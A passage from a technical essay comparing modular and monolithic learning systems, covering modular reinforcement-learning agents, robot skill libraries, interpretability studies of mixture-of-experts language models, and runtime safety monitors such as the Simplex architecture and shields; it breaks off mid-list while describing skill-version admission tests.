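Learning agents usually need an initial period of random movement to explore their surroundings. Dulberg and colleagues varied this period from 1 step to 10,000. The monolithic agent did better with longer periods, but the modular agent did at least as well as the best monolithic agents with a single step, followed by 1% random moves. They suggest that pursuing one need makes the agent explore in ways that help it meet the others. When the water network leads the agent to water, for example, the food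 network learns about a part of the grid that it would not have led the agent to.

Halfway through a run of 30,000 steps, the researchers fixed one level at 20, which neither agent had encountered before. The modular agent kept its other three levels near 5, while the monolithic agent's were badly disturbed and did not clearly recover. Both agents kept learning after the change, so this experiment doesn't compare switching with retraining either.

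The modular agent also had more information, because it received a separate reward for each need. The agents' rewards followed different formulas, which matters a great deal in the second test. If *d* is a level's distance from 5, each small network was rewarded for reducing *d*² for its own need, while the monolithic agent was rewarded for reducing the square root of the sum of *d*⁴ over all four needs.

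If one level is 1 away from its target and the others are on target, correcting it earns a reward of 1 under either formula. If another level is stuck at 20, 15 away from its target, the small network still receives 1 for the same correction. The monolithic agent receives only about 0.002, because its total falls from √(15⁴ + 1), or about 225.002, to 225. Unless the researchers changed the formula when they held that level at 20, the monolithic agent had almost no incentive to correct its other levels. Its failure may therefore come from how its reward was combined, and a single network trained on the sum of the four separate rewards would have been a fairer baseline.

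A fuller study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports similar advantages in various simulated environments. It also reports that modular agents coped well as the number of needs grew. The monolithic agents again learned from a single combined measure of success, so the two kinds of agent still learned from different information.

### Coping without switching or retraining

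Sometimes a network can handle a change with the weights it already has. In *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki (2024) tested how a network's internal structure affects this ability. They trained agents to steer towards a target that was visible for only 0.3 seconds, then froze the weights and changed the task. In one test the controls moved the agent up to twice as fast as before, and in another something pushed it off course.

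The modular agent had one part that estimated its position and another that used the estimate, while the non-modular agent had a single part that did everything. All the designs had a similar number of parameters. The modular agent coped better with both changes, and its errors were about as small as those of trained monkeys. Non-modular agents improved when trained for 100,000 trials instead of 10,000, but they still generalised worse.

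Much of the difference came from how the agents estimated their own movement. An agent can predict its speed from its control command or observe it from the moving scene, and both estimates are noisy. In the main training runs, the noise was 0.2 for prediction and 0.1 for observation. For a single speed estimate, the best weight for observation is then 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.8.

Suppose the controls become twice as strong, so the agent expects a speed of 1 but observes 2. With a weight of 0.8 on observation, it estimates 1.8, which is nearly right. With a weight of 0.2, it estimates 1.2, underestimates how far it has travelled, and overshoots the target. The modular agent learned to rely on the better source, while the non-modular agent relied too much on prediction. Longer training corrected this, but the non-modular agent still steered less efficiently.

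This experiment tests structure inside a network, not switching. Every part runs at every step, no arbiter chooses among them, and they train end to end. The designers also used their knowledge of the task to decide which information each part receives. When they gave the same two parts less restricted information, the agent did no better than one with a single part for judging actions. A modular structure can also be wrong for a new task, as when observation became much noisier than prediction and the non-modular agent did better.

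### Recombining skills for a new task

Robot studies from 2026 come closer to a direct comparison. *SkillPlug* (Ding and Wang, 2026) adds a library of four or eight skills to existing robot policies. Each skill is a list of numbers that steers the network towards a simple movement, such as opening the gripper. A router produces a new blend of the skills for each short series of actions. The researchers train the skills, router and policy together on many tasks. For a new task, they freeze the skills and most of the network, then train only the router and the final layers that produce movements.

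They compared this with the same policies without a library, giving both the same few demonstrations of each new task. The table shows average success rates.

| Test | Demonstrations per task | Without library | With library |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (simulated) | 5 | 44.9% | 83.2% |
| DISCOVERSE (simulated) | 10 | 29.7% | 47.8% |
| Real robot, three tasks | 5 | 30% | 58% |

The LIBERO result is the most convincing because the two policies were about equally good at their original tasks. On DISCOVERSE, the policy with the library was already far better before it saw the new tasks. In both simulated tests, however, the policy without a library could adjust only its final layers. Ding and Wang never fine-tuned the whole policy, so they did not compare their library with full retraining.

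The policy with the library also had extra parameters, but these alone probably don't explain its advantage. In one run on DISCOVERSE, Ding and Wang kept the library and router but left out the training objectives that make skills compact, distinct and tied to particular movements. Average success on the new tasks was 27.5%, about the same as with no library. So adding a library and router doesn't seem to be enough unless the policy also learns useful skills. The library stays fixed after the first stage of training, which limits the method when a new task needs a movement that the library lacks.

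A skill library can also grow as the robot takes on more tasks. In *Generalizable robotic manipulation through compositional skill reuse*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) first gave a real robot arm four skills for sorting objects: approach, track, pick and place. For each of three further tasks, they added one new skill and otherwise reused the existing ones.

| New task | Reused skills | New skill | Success in 30 trials |
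|---|---|---|---|
| Pouring water | Approach, track, pick | Pour | 80.0% |
| Inserting a plug | Approach | Insert | 83.3% |
| Turning over a package | Approach, pick | Flip | 76.7% |

These results show that the old skills worked in new combinations without retraining. But engineers designed the new skills by hand, and they still had to train the object detectors on pictures of the task scenes. Ren and colleagues claim in the abstract that reuse cut deployment time by 40–80%, but in the main text they call the setup times behind that range illustrative. They also did not compare the skills with a single policy trained on the same tasks.

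A skill from another task can sometimes hinder an agent. *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026) tested robot-controlling agents with one skill that had been useful on a related task. One agent's success rate rose from 30% to 44%, but a stronger agent's fell from 60% to 56%, a drop small enough to be chance. The agents' average times fell by 23% and 44%, so reuse can save time even when it doesn't improve the success rate.

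### When nothing in the library fits

A robot without a suitable skill has to learn one, but its earlier experience may help. *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) describes a robot that could pick up cubes and had to learn to pick up a soft sponge. Trained on only 10 sponge demonstrations, it succeeded 5% of the time. When the researchers also trained the skill on the old cube demonstrations, it succeeded 70% of the time. A single network could reuse the same data, so this gain isn't evidence for keeping skills separate.

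Old skills can also collect data for a new one. In Uchibe (2018), *Cooperative and Competitive Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, several policies share control of an agent, and an arbiter picks those with higher expected rewards more often. All the policies learn from the results, whichever one acted. On simulated control tasks, a complex network learned faster this way than when trained alone, because simpler policies soon reached situations worth learning from. A hand-written controller could do the same. The delivery robot's hinged-door skill might at least bring its hand to the handle of a sliding door, where a new skill could start practising.

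Learning several small skills may be quicker than learning a whole task at once. In *On Simple Reactive Neural Networks for Behaviour-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Pore and Aragon-Camarasa (2020) taught a simulated robot to pick up a block and move it to a target. Training separate skills for approaching, grasping and moving took 6,000 attempts, and training an arbiter to choose among them took another 2,000. They report that an end-to-end approach needed 95,000.

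However, people had already done part of the work by dividing the task into three skills and writing programs that carried out the other two while the robot learned one. Training the skills separately was also not enough to make learning much faster. Pore and Aragon-Camarasa tried four ways of training the skills, and three of them took about as long as end-to-end training or were only slightly faster. The fast method trained the skills separately but had them share the layers that process the robot's inputs, and it froze those layers after the first skill.

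Some systems add skills automatically. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes LOTUS, which finds recurring skills in demonstrations of each new task and uses them to expand or update its skill library. *LiMoDE* (2026) describes a system that adds small experts for each new task and uses a router to combine them with the old ones. A robot learning to move to a mug can then build on what it learned about moving to a bowl.

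Adding experts does not always beat retraining one policy. *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* (2026) trained robot policies on a series of tasks and measured average success across all of them. Plain fine-tuning on one task after another reached 7.8%, and a system with skill-specific experts reached 28.6%. Fine-tuning with replay of earlier tasks reached about 70%, and the paper's own method, which also uses replay, reached 83.2%. The researchers may not have got the best out of the expert system, since it was a competitor to their method, but the gap between it and simple replay is large.

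The low score for plain fine-tuning is consistent with *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026), which reports severe forgetting when a policy learns from a series of real-world demonstrations. But *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found that large pretrained policies need only a small amount of replay to keep their old abilities, so engineers may not have to store all their old demonstrations.

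## Do the components do separate jobs that people can understand?

Engineers have no list of parts to inspect when a single network goes wrong, even if it can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. Many people therefore favour modular systems, hoping that they can use the separate components to see how a system reached its result.

An observer may want to know which component acted, what it does in general, and why the arbiter chose it. Suppose the delivery robot's log has an entry showing that the hinged-door skill started at 14:03. The observer can tell which skill acted, but can learn from its name only what the engineers meant it to do. In the robot-arm study by Qin and colleagues, four modules had different labels even though each had learned the whole task.

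To find out why the robot chose the skill, engineers have to examine the arbiter. A behaviour tree can record which condition was true. An arbiter with learned values can record the scores it assigned, such as 6 for the skill and 5 for a detour, but not what in the camera image led to those scores. A language model can generate an explanation of its choice, though the explanation may not match what determined it.

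Experts inside a language model are harder to understand because they have numbers instead of names. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 sparse layers of 128 experts each and uses 8 experts per layer for each token. A complete log of the experts used would have 384 entries per token, or 192,000 for a 500-token answer. The log would be exact but of little use to anyone who didn't know what each expert does.

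### Do the same experts work on every subject?

Some researchers report experts that are used more often for a particular field, such as biology or code, while others find that routers respond mainly to grammar or to the token itself. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that a small group of experts, which they call the Standing Committee, handles much of the processing whatever the subject.

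They gave three models questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and sorted its 57 subjects into nine domains such as physics and the humanities. For each domain, they ranked the experts in every layer by the router's average probability. An expert was a candidate for a layer's committee if it ranked in the top six or eight, depending on how many experts the model uses per token, in more than 80% of the domains. They kept the candidates that best combined a high rank with a steady one across domains, which left one to five experts per layer.

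The domains' lists of top experts were very similar. Their overlap, measured as the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one, averaged about 0.87 in all three models. Two lists of eight have an overlap of 7/9, or 0.78, if they share seven experts and 1 if they share all eight, so two domains typically had seven or eight experts in common.

| Model | Experts used per token | Committee's share of router weight, by layer | Layers where it exceeds half |
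|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 14.5–44.0% | 0 of 16 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64, plus 2 shared | 20.4–70.5% | 10 of 26 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 14.2–67.0% | 5 of 48 |

According to the paper's abstract, the committee consistently captures most of the router's weight, but it does so in only 15 of the 90 layers. In some layers the committee is a single expert with about 15% of the weight, little more than the 12.5% each expert would have if eight chosen experts shared the weight equally.

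The result may also depend on the researchers' default of recording the router's choices only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts often end in the same words whatever the subject, and the router would tend to send identical endings to the same experts. The researchers also tested web text in ten languages, where endings should vary more. They still found committees of one to four experts in the layers reported, with between 12% and 66% of the weight.

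The committees' membership was sensitive to the number of experts used per token. When Wang, Xu and colleagues made OLMoE use six experts instead of eight, only 39% of the original members remained. With four, 17% remained, and with 12 or 16, less than 30% did.

The researchers switched off one layer's committee at a time in DeepSeek-V2-Lite to test whether the committees matter. Correct answers fell from 39% to 12%, 9% or 3%, depending on the layer, and cases with no answer rose from 3% to more than a third. In the worst case, only about 5% of the answers the model gave were correct, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This suggests that the model had lost the ability to answer in the required form, rather than knowledge of a subject. The researchers acknowledge that they did not systematically compare this with switching off other experts that the router uses equally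 often, so the damage might not be specific to committees.

An expert can be active in every subject and still do one narrow job. Chemistry and law questions both contain question marks and the word "the", and two of the models repeatedly sent such tokens to committee members. The study is therefore good evidence that experts are not divided by school subject, but weak evidence against specialisation in general.

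### Looking for narrow jobs inside experts

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) found many experts with narrow jobs. The paper begins with neurons, the individual numbers that a feed-forward block computes before its output. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts, such as French text and closing brackets, so its activity doesn't show which one is present.

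They compared sparse models with dense ones, in which the whole feed-forward block processes every token. Their method, sparse probing, tests how many neurons someone would have to read to detect a concept:

1. Collect 5,000 tokens, half of which are examples of the concept, such as text inside a LaTeX formula. (LaTeX is a system for typesetting mathematics.)
2. Record every neuron's activity on these tokens. If a neuron averages 0.9 on examples and 0.1 on other tokens, its difference is 0.8.
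3. Keep the *k* neurons with the largest differences and train a simple classifier to recognise the concept from them alone.
4. Score the classifier on tokens held back from its training. The score, called F1, runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed examples and false alarms.

If a single neuron is enough for a good score, the concept has a clear location in the network. If the score is poor with one neuron but good with 64, the network spreads the concept over many neurons.

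Across 12 models and 58 concepts, experts in sparse models often scored close to 1 with a single neuron, while dense models often did much worse. The gap was largest with one neuron, and wider in models that use a smaller fraction of their experts. OLMoE also beat OLMo-7B, a dense relative that has about the same total size but uses seven times as many parameters per token, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

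However, the way the researchers chose their results favours sparse models. For each concept, they reported the best score from probing every layer of a dense model, or every expert in every layer of a sparse one. A dense model with 32 layers has 32 candidates, while OLMoE, with 16 layers of 64 experts, has 1,024. If all the candidates are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of 32 scores will be about 0.06 too high on average, and the best of 1,024 about 0.10.

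The researchers also probed each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. If OLMoE's router spread 5,000 tokens evenly, each expert would receive 625, with about 156 of them left for the final test. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 78 would be left for the final test. Smaller tests have larger random errors, so picking the best result exaggerates the score most in the sparsest models, which also did best.

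The filtering can also change the mix of tokens. If 95% of the tokens an expert receives are examples of the concept, a classifier that always predicts the concept scores 0.97 without using any neuron. If nobody rebalanced the filtered tokens, some high scores may show that the router had already separated the concept, which is useful to know but isn't evidence about neurons.

The comparison would be fairer if the best expert were chosen on one set of tokens and scored on another, and if the dense model's best group of neurons were chosen from as many groups as there are experts. Herbst and colleagues reasonably describe their result as an upper bound. The result suggests that, for many concepts, a sparse model has a neuron somewhere that clearly represents the concept, but not that a typical expert is easy to interpret.

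### From neurons to labels

The researchers then labelled hundreds of whole experts in three models. For each one, they collected 20 passages in which its output, scaled by the router's weight, was largest. A language model read the passages, along with the words that the expert made more likely, and wrote a one-sentence description. Some of the experts had very specific jobs:

| Model and layer | What the expert does |
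|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 1 | Completes chemical and biological word endings, such as "-amine" |
| ERNIE-4.5, layer 15 | Continues phrases after words such as "and", as in "and the like" |
| OLMoE, layer 4 | Continues patents and legal documents |
| OLMoE, layer 15 | Closes brackets in LaTeX |
| Qwen3, layer 44 | Continues descriptions of Iranian provinces, counties and districts |

A language model checked each description by judging whether it fitted ten passages in which the expert was active and ten in which others were. Most descriptions scored above 0.8, compared with 0.67 for answering yes to every passage. Each description was based on the 20 passages in which the expert was most active, so it may leave out what the expert does the rest of the time.

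The researchers also tested 30 OLMoE experts on 20 sentences each, written from the experts' descriptions alone. For example, an expert that completes idioms should act at the second "the" in "We need to address the elephant in the room" and make "room" more likely. The expert being tested was usually among the eight in its layer that added most to the expected word's score, and sometimes it added the most.

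That result is weaker than it sounds. Only eight experts in a layer act on any one token, so a place in the top eight shows little more than that the router picked the expert and the expert favoured the word. The router skipped the labelled expert 80% of the time on sentences written for other experts, but it uses only 8 of 64 experts, so it skips an average expert 87.5% of the time anyway. The useful evidence is the contrast with the expert's own sentences, for which the router consistently chose it.

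Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in fine-grained tasks. They sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 groups and measured how far each expert's favoured words differed from the average for its layer. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 groups. This is partly arithmetic, because splitting groups more finely can reveal differences but can't hide any. An expert in all of biology would also favour the small groups about bees and cells. The low scores with 10 groups support the conclusion better, since they are direct evidence against experts specialising in broad subjects.

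### Is an expert the right unit to study?

The researchers in these studies chose the groups themselves. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to find the categories. It learns to rebuild a layer's output from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Many features are easy to describe, such as "Java import statements". They trained an autoencoder with about a million features for each of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

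A sparse layer adds up its experts' outputs, so the strength of an active feature divides exactly among the experts:

strength = *b* + Σⱼ *gⱼ*(*w* · *uⱼ*)

- *uⱼ* is the output of expert *j*, and *gⱼ* is the router's weight for it.
- *w* is the feature's own list of weights, and *w* · *uⱼ* measures how strongly the expert's output matches it.
- *b* is a constant.

An expert's contribution to a feature's strength is its router weight multiplied by its match, so an expert with a low weight can still contribute the most. If expert A has a weight of 0.1 and a match of 8, it adds 0.8. If expert B has a weight of 0.4 and a match of 0.5, it adds 0.2. A supplies 80% of their combined contribution with a quarter of B's weight, and counting the router's choices would miss this. In layer 30, the expert with the most router weight had 23% of it on average, while the largest contributor to a feature supplied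 51%.

The researchers said an expert dominated a feature if it supplied, on average, at least a fifth of the experts' positive contributions to that feature. More than half of the features in each layer had exactly one dominant expert, and 85–93% had one or two. Dominance was spread across many experts, though unevenly. The ten experts that dominated the most features accounted for 20–30% of all pairings of a dominant expert with a feature, compared with 7.8% if every expert had dominated the same number.

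This seems to contradict the committee study of the same model because the two results rest on different measures. Router weight measures how much traffic an expert gets, so an expert that handles "the" can rank very high. Zhuo and colleagues counted each feature once, however often it occurs. An expert can therefore handle a lot of traffic while dominating relatively few features.

They used GPT-5.5 to describe up to 2,000 features for each expert in layer 30. For four experts, they also measured how many of the expert's features matched its apparent theme, and compared this with how many features dominated by other experts matched it.

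| Expert | Theme | Its own features | Other experts' features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Java | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| 57 | Front-end web code | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| 1 | Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| 76 | Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

These four are chosen examples, and other experts specialize less clearly. Expert 72 deals with both algorithms and physical fitness. An average expert in the layer dominates about 9,000 features, so even an accurate label is a very short summary. When GPT-5.5 sorted all 128 labels into groups, 36 experts fell into groups that aren't subjects, such as punctuation and document structure, so a study that sorted experts only by subject would have misclassified them.

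The analysis covers one model and depends on how well the autoencoder captures the layer. It also leaves out negative contributions, so an expert that mainly suppresses a feature would not show up.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored individual neurons in six models by each neuron's activity, its expert's router weight and the size of its effect on the layer's output. They used nine kinds of text, including maths, medicine, code and Chinese, and selected the highest-scoring 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each kind.

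Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58–74% of their top neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15–24%. Random sets would share about 6%. The top neurons therefore differ by domain, but they also differ by format. Multiple-choice and free-form texts with the same kind of content shared only about 35% of their top neurons, averaged over several set sizes, so a label based only on multiple-choice questions may partly describe the format.

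The researchers then looked at neurons that were important for only one domain. Between 13% and 23% of the experts had an unusually large share of a given domain's neurons, and together these experts held 66–83% of them. (The paper's introduction gives a slightly lower range.) But an unusually large share can still be a minority. If maths neurons make up 10% of the domain-specific neurons in a layer and 25% of those in one expert, that expert has an unusually large share of maths neurons, even though three quarters of its domain-specific neurons belong to other domains. This helps to explain the dispute, because a router can send more maths to an expert that also does many other jobs.

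A router's choice of expert depends on both the token and its context. Zhou and colleagues found that tokens common to all domains cause some of the overlap in the neurons that different domains use, but that the domains still differ in the neurons they use for those tokens. If routers responded only to the token, a word like "the" would use the same neurons in maths and medicine. This is only a partial explanation, because it doesn't account for a particular choice, such as why a router chose expert 50 over expert 57 at one point in a program.

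Labels can also go out of date during training. The ranking of OLMoE's experts by importance hardly changed between successive saved versions (median correlation 0.99), while the ranking of its neurons changed more (0.94). These small changes accumulated, so that the correlation between the first and last versions of pre-training was only 0.34. Both rankings were almost fixed after the first round of fine-tuning on example answers, so it makes sense to label a model after that point.

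Pruning makes a model smaller by removing parts of it. Removing whole experts preserved performance better than removing neurons in some comparisons but not all. With half of Qwen3 removed, the average score fell from 78.5 to 60.8 when a method removed whole experts, and to 52.7 or 40.2 with two methods that removed neurons. With a quarter of GLM-4.7-Flash removed, the score fell from 74.7 to 69.0 for whole experts, and to 67.9 or 71.9 for neurons.

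Researchers can therefore reasonably look for the source of a feature in a single expert, but a single expert doesn't correspond well to a subject like medicine. To describe a subject, they need a group of experts or a set of neurons spread across many experts.

### Training groups of experts to share a subject

EMO, a model by Wang and colleagues, shows that training can produce such groups. Its router first averages each expert's probability over all the tokens in a document. The experts with the highest averages form a limited pool for that document, and the router then selects eight experts from the pool for each token.

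Here is a smaller example with four experts, a pool of two and one expert per token:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the document | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| One token in a standard model | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| The same token in EMO | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

A standard model sends this token to expert 3. In EMO, the pool contains only experts 1 and 2, so the token goes to expert 1. If the token is "the", a single expert in grammatical articles can no longer serve every document, so the experts in each pool have to handle "the".

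Nobody tells the model what a document is about. The researchers avoid the conflict between balancing and specialisation by balancing over many documents at once. They also vary the pool size at random between 8 and 127 experts, because with a fixed size the model worked badly when they later kept a different number of experts.

EMO and a standard model had the same design and trained on the same trillion tokens, followed by a final 50 billion. These are the scores with all 128 experts available:

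| Test | Standard | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests of written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K, school arithmetic problems | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO scores 1.8 points lower than the standard model on written answers and 1.9 points lower on arithmetic, although Wang and colleagues say that it matches the standard model. In shorter runs of 130 billion tokens, it scored 1.8 and 1.0 points lower on the same tests. The differences are small, but they appear at both training lengths, which suggests that the restriction lowers performance.

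The benefit appears when the researchers keep only the experts most relevant to a subject. The gap between the models is even wider when they keep an eighth of the experts than when they keep a quarter.

| Experts kept | Loss in the standard model | Loss in EMO |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | about 10 points | about 1 point |
| An eighth | about 15 points | about 3 points |

These are averages over the subjects in MMLU and MMLU-Pro. A few example questions were enough to choose which experts to keep. When the researchers added the pool rule only in the last stage of training, the model showed signs of the same structure, but training with the rule from the start worked best.

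To see what the groups had in common, the researchers sorted tokens into 32 clusters according to the experts the router favoured. In the standard model the clusters again reflected grammar, while in EMO they included health, news reporting and US politics. Tokens from one document have to share a pool of experts, so the method partly guarantees that they end up together. The more interesting result is that different documents on health use similar pools, which the method doesn't guarantee.

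A comparison of 20 million web documents in 24 human-labelled domains gave a similar result. The standard model used very similar experts for most pairs of domains, with a similarity above 0.6 (1 means identical use). In EMO the similarity was below 0.4, particularly in later layers. Early layers showed little division by subject in either model.

Sparse routing alone tends to produce parts with narrow jobs, many of them related to grammar or format, though some parts have several unrelated jobs. Developers have to train a model specifically to get groups of experts that correspond to subjects. Engineers who build skills separately give each one an intended purpose, but they still have to check that it does what its name suggests. Wang and colleagues suggest that an observer could watch for mismatches in a model like EMO, such as a maths question that activates creative-writing experts, but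 they have not tested this.

### How to test a label

A label is a prediction about what will change if the component is missing. If an expert closes LaTeX brackets, removing it should cause mistakes with LaTeX brackets and few others. The researchers should write the test sentences before removing anything, and take them from different sources and formats than the passages behind the label. They also need to remove a comparison expert from the same layer that handles about as many tokens. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

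| | LaTeX brackets closed correctly | Other words predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 98% | 60% |
| Labelled expert removed | 70% | 60% |
| Comparison expert removed | 97% | 58% |

This pattern would support the label. If removing the labelled expert also cut the second score to 40%, the expert would do far more than close brackets. If neither score changed, the label might be wrong, or another expert might have done the same job. Zhuo and colleagues found pairs of experts with overlapping features, including one pair that deals with punctuation, so researchers may have to remove both experts in a pair.

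The reverse test, used in EMO, keeps only the labelled experts. It shows that a group is enough for a subject, but not that the subject depends on the group or that the group does nothing else. Calling a group "maths experts" is justified only if removing it damages performance on maths and leaves performance on history mostly intact. Zhuo and colleagues similarly predict that removing an expert will mainly affect the features it dominates, but they leave this for others to test.

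Removing an expert doesn't show why the router chose it. To find out why, researchers have to keep the experts fixed and change the input one detail at a time. They could put the same closing bracket in a LaTeX formula, a computer program and an ordinary sentence, and record when the router's choice changes. For the delivery robot, engineers could show the arbiter the same door with and without a handle. If the robot picks the hinged-door skill whenever there is a handle, they have learned that the handle affects the choice, which they couldn't have learned from the skill's name or the log.

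## Does a modular design give people more control over the system?

People may want to overrule a component while it runs, replace it with another version, or remove it along with everything it learned. Even if they can stop a component at any moment, they may not be able to remove everything it learned.

### Overruling a controller in time

Engineers often want to use a complex controller because it performs well, but can't prove that it is safe. In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, which lets them use one more safely. It combines an unverified complex controller, a simple one that engineers have proved safe, and a monitor. The complex controller normally runs the system, but if it nears an unsafe state, the monitor hands control to the simple one while recovery is still possible. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares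 this to a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and set of brakes.

Sha illustrates the idea with list sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. The system lets a fast, unverified program rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any. It then checks that the result is in order, which takes one pass through the list. If the fast program is wrong or late, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct.

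A moving vehicle can't undo a bad command, so its monitor has to check whether the simple fallback controller could still keep the vehicle safe after the command is carried out. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. For example, a car driving at full speed towards a wall two metres away is in an unrecoverable state, even though it hasn't crashed yet.

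Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. Its fallback controller brakes at 5 m/s², so the vehicle needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The monitor checks the gap every half second, and between checks the complex controller can accelerate at up to 2 m/s². In the worst case, the vehicle covers 10.25 metres before the next check and reaches 21 metres per second. It then needs another 44.1 metres to stop. The monitor can therefore leave the complex controller in charge only if the gap is at least 54.35 metres.

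| Case | Gap when braking starts | Distance needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold, gap is 54 m at a check | 54 m | 40 m | Stops with 14 m to spare |
| Monitor allows only for braking, gap is 41 m at a check | 30.8 m | 44.1 m | Hits the obstacle at 11.6 m/s |
| Wet road halves the braking, gap is 54 m at a check | 54 m | 80 m | Hits it at 11.4 m/s |
| Sensor reads 15 m too far, true gap is 45 m at a check | 34.8 m | 44.1 m | Hits it at 9.7 m/s |

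In the second case, the monitor's rule is wrong. In the last two, the monitor and the fallback work as designed, but the road model or the sensor reading is wrong.

If engineers assumed that the road was always wet, the monitor would have to intervene at about 98 metres even on a dry road, leaving the complex controller much less freedom. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce this loss of freedom by preparing several verified fallbacks and calculating the safe region for current conditions while the system runs. The vehicle could then have one limit for dry roads and another for wet ones, as long as it can detect which it is on.

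According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the fallback only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, not do the complex controller's job. An office robot can do this by stopping, but an aircraft can't. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose secondary controller is based on the control laws of the older 747. The more complex normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary one can handle.

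The guarantee also depends on the computer. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a Simplex system is safe only if the monitor and the fallback execute correctly. Sha adds that the monitor and fallback must run on time and be protected from corruption by faults in the complex software. Physical damage can also break the guarantee, because a vehicle with worn brakes no longer matches the one in the proof. Switching back and forth between two controllers can make the system unstable even if each controller is stable on its own, so engineers need a safe rule for returning control.

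Engineers don't always have to verify the fallback in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this verification with checks made while the system runs. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of simulated F-16 aircraft occasionally produced unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions. With this approach, safety depends more on the monitor that runs the checks and on its model of how the aircraft move.

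### Shielding a learned policy

A shield checks each action that a learned policy proposes and changes only the unsafe ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced a way to generate shields automatically from formal safety rules and a simplified model of the environment. In its tests, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones. The main drawback is that someone has to supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when.

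The shield doesn't need information about how the policy works inside, so engineers can put one around a monolithic network as easily as around a library of skills. The same is true of Simplex. Both give people control through a separate component outside the learned policy, so neither is a reason to divide the policy into modules.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) measured how a shield affected a policy that controls a robot from images and instructions.

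| | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a collision | 65.6% | 27.3% |
| Tasks completed | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Tasks completed safely | 29.4% | 50.4% |

Task success was about 1.6 percentage points lower with the shield. That difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers also couldn't show that the true difference was within 3 points. The shield's effect on collisions was much clearer. Without it, more than half of the completed tasks involved a collision, compared with fewer than a fifth with it. Even with the shield, collisions happened in more than a quarter of all attempts.

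Shields can reduce performance more in other settings. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a shielded agent may earn less reward where risky behaviour is rewarded. In one group of tasks in *VLPSA* (2026), a shield lowered the overall success rate but nearly doubled the rate of safe success. Some failures occurred because the policy kept trying to pick up an object that the shield blocked it from touching. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) warns that a correction can also put the robot in a situation unlike those in its demonstrations. A bad handover between skills causes the same problem.

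A shield's effectiveness also depends on what it can observe. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compared shields that receive the exact state of a simulated scene with shields that work from images and language. The shields with the exact state, which a real robot would not have, preserved task performance and enforced safety more reliably.

A shield can prevent most safety violations and still be badly designed. Qin and colleagues built one for simulated robot arms and at first judged it by how many violations it prevented, which was 98–100% on five tasks. But they had placed a forbidden zone in the middle of the robot's workspace, and near that zone the shield replaced every action with no movement. This happened on 75–100% of steps, and the robot completed none of the six tasks. The blocked movements are better evidence than the success rate that the shield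 worked by stopping the robot, because even without the shield, the robot succeeded on only one task, in 2% of attempts.

On the sixth task, which used two arms, the shield removed only 35% of violations because it monitored just one arm. Qin and colleagues recommend checking a shield on movements known to be good before testing it on dangerous ones. A shield that blocks all movement would pass every test on dangerous movements.

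### Replacing a skill and going back

Engineers who replace a skill need to check whether the new version is better and be able to restore the old one if it isn't. With ordinary software, they can read the changes and run tests that have known answers. A retrained skill is only a new set of weights, so they have to run it many times and compare the results statistically.

Qin and colleagues built a system that gives each skill a version number and keeps the old versions. They compared three policies for handling a new version:

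- Accept everything.
- Admission test: run the new and current versions for 30 fresh attempts each, and accept the new one only if its average reward is no more than 10% lower.
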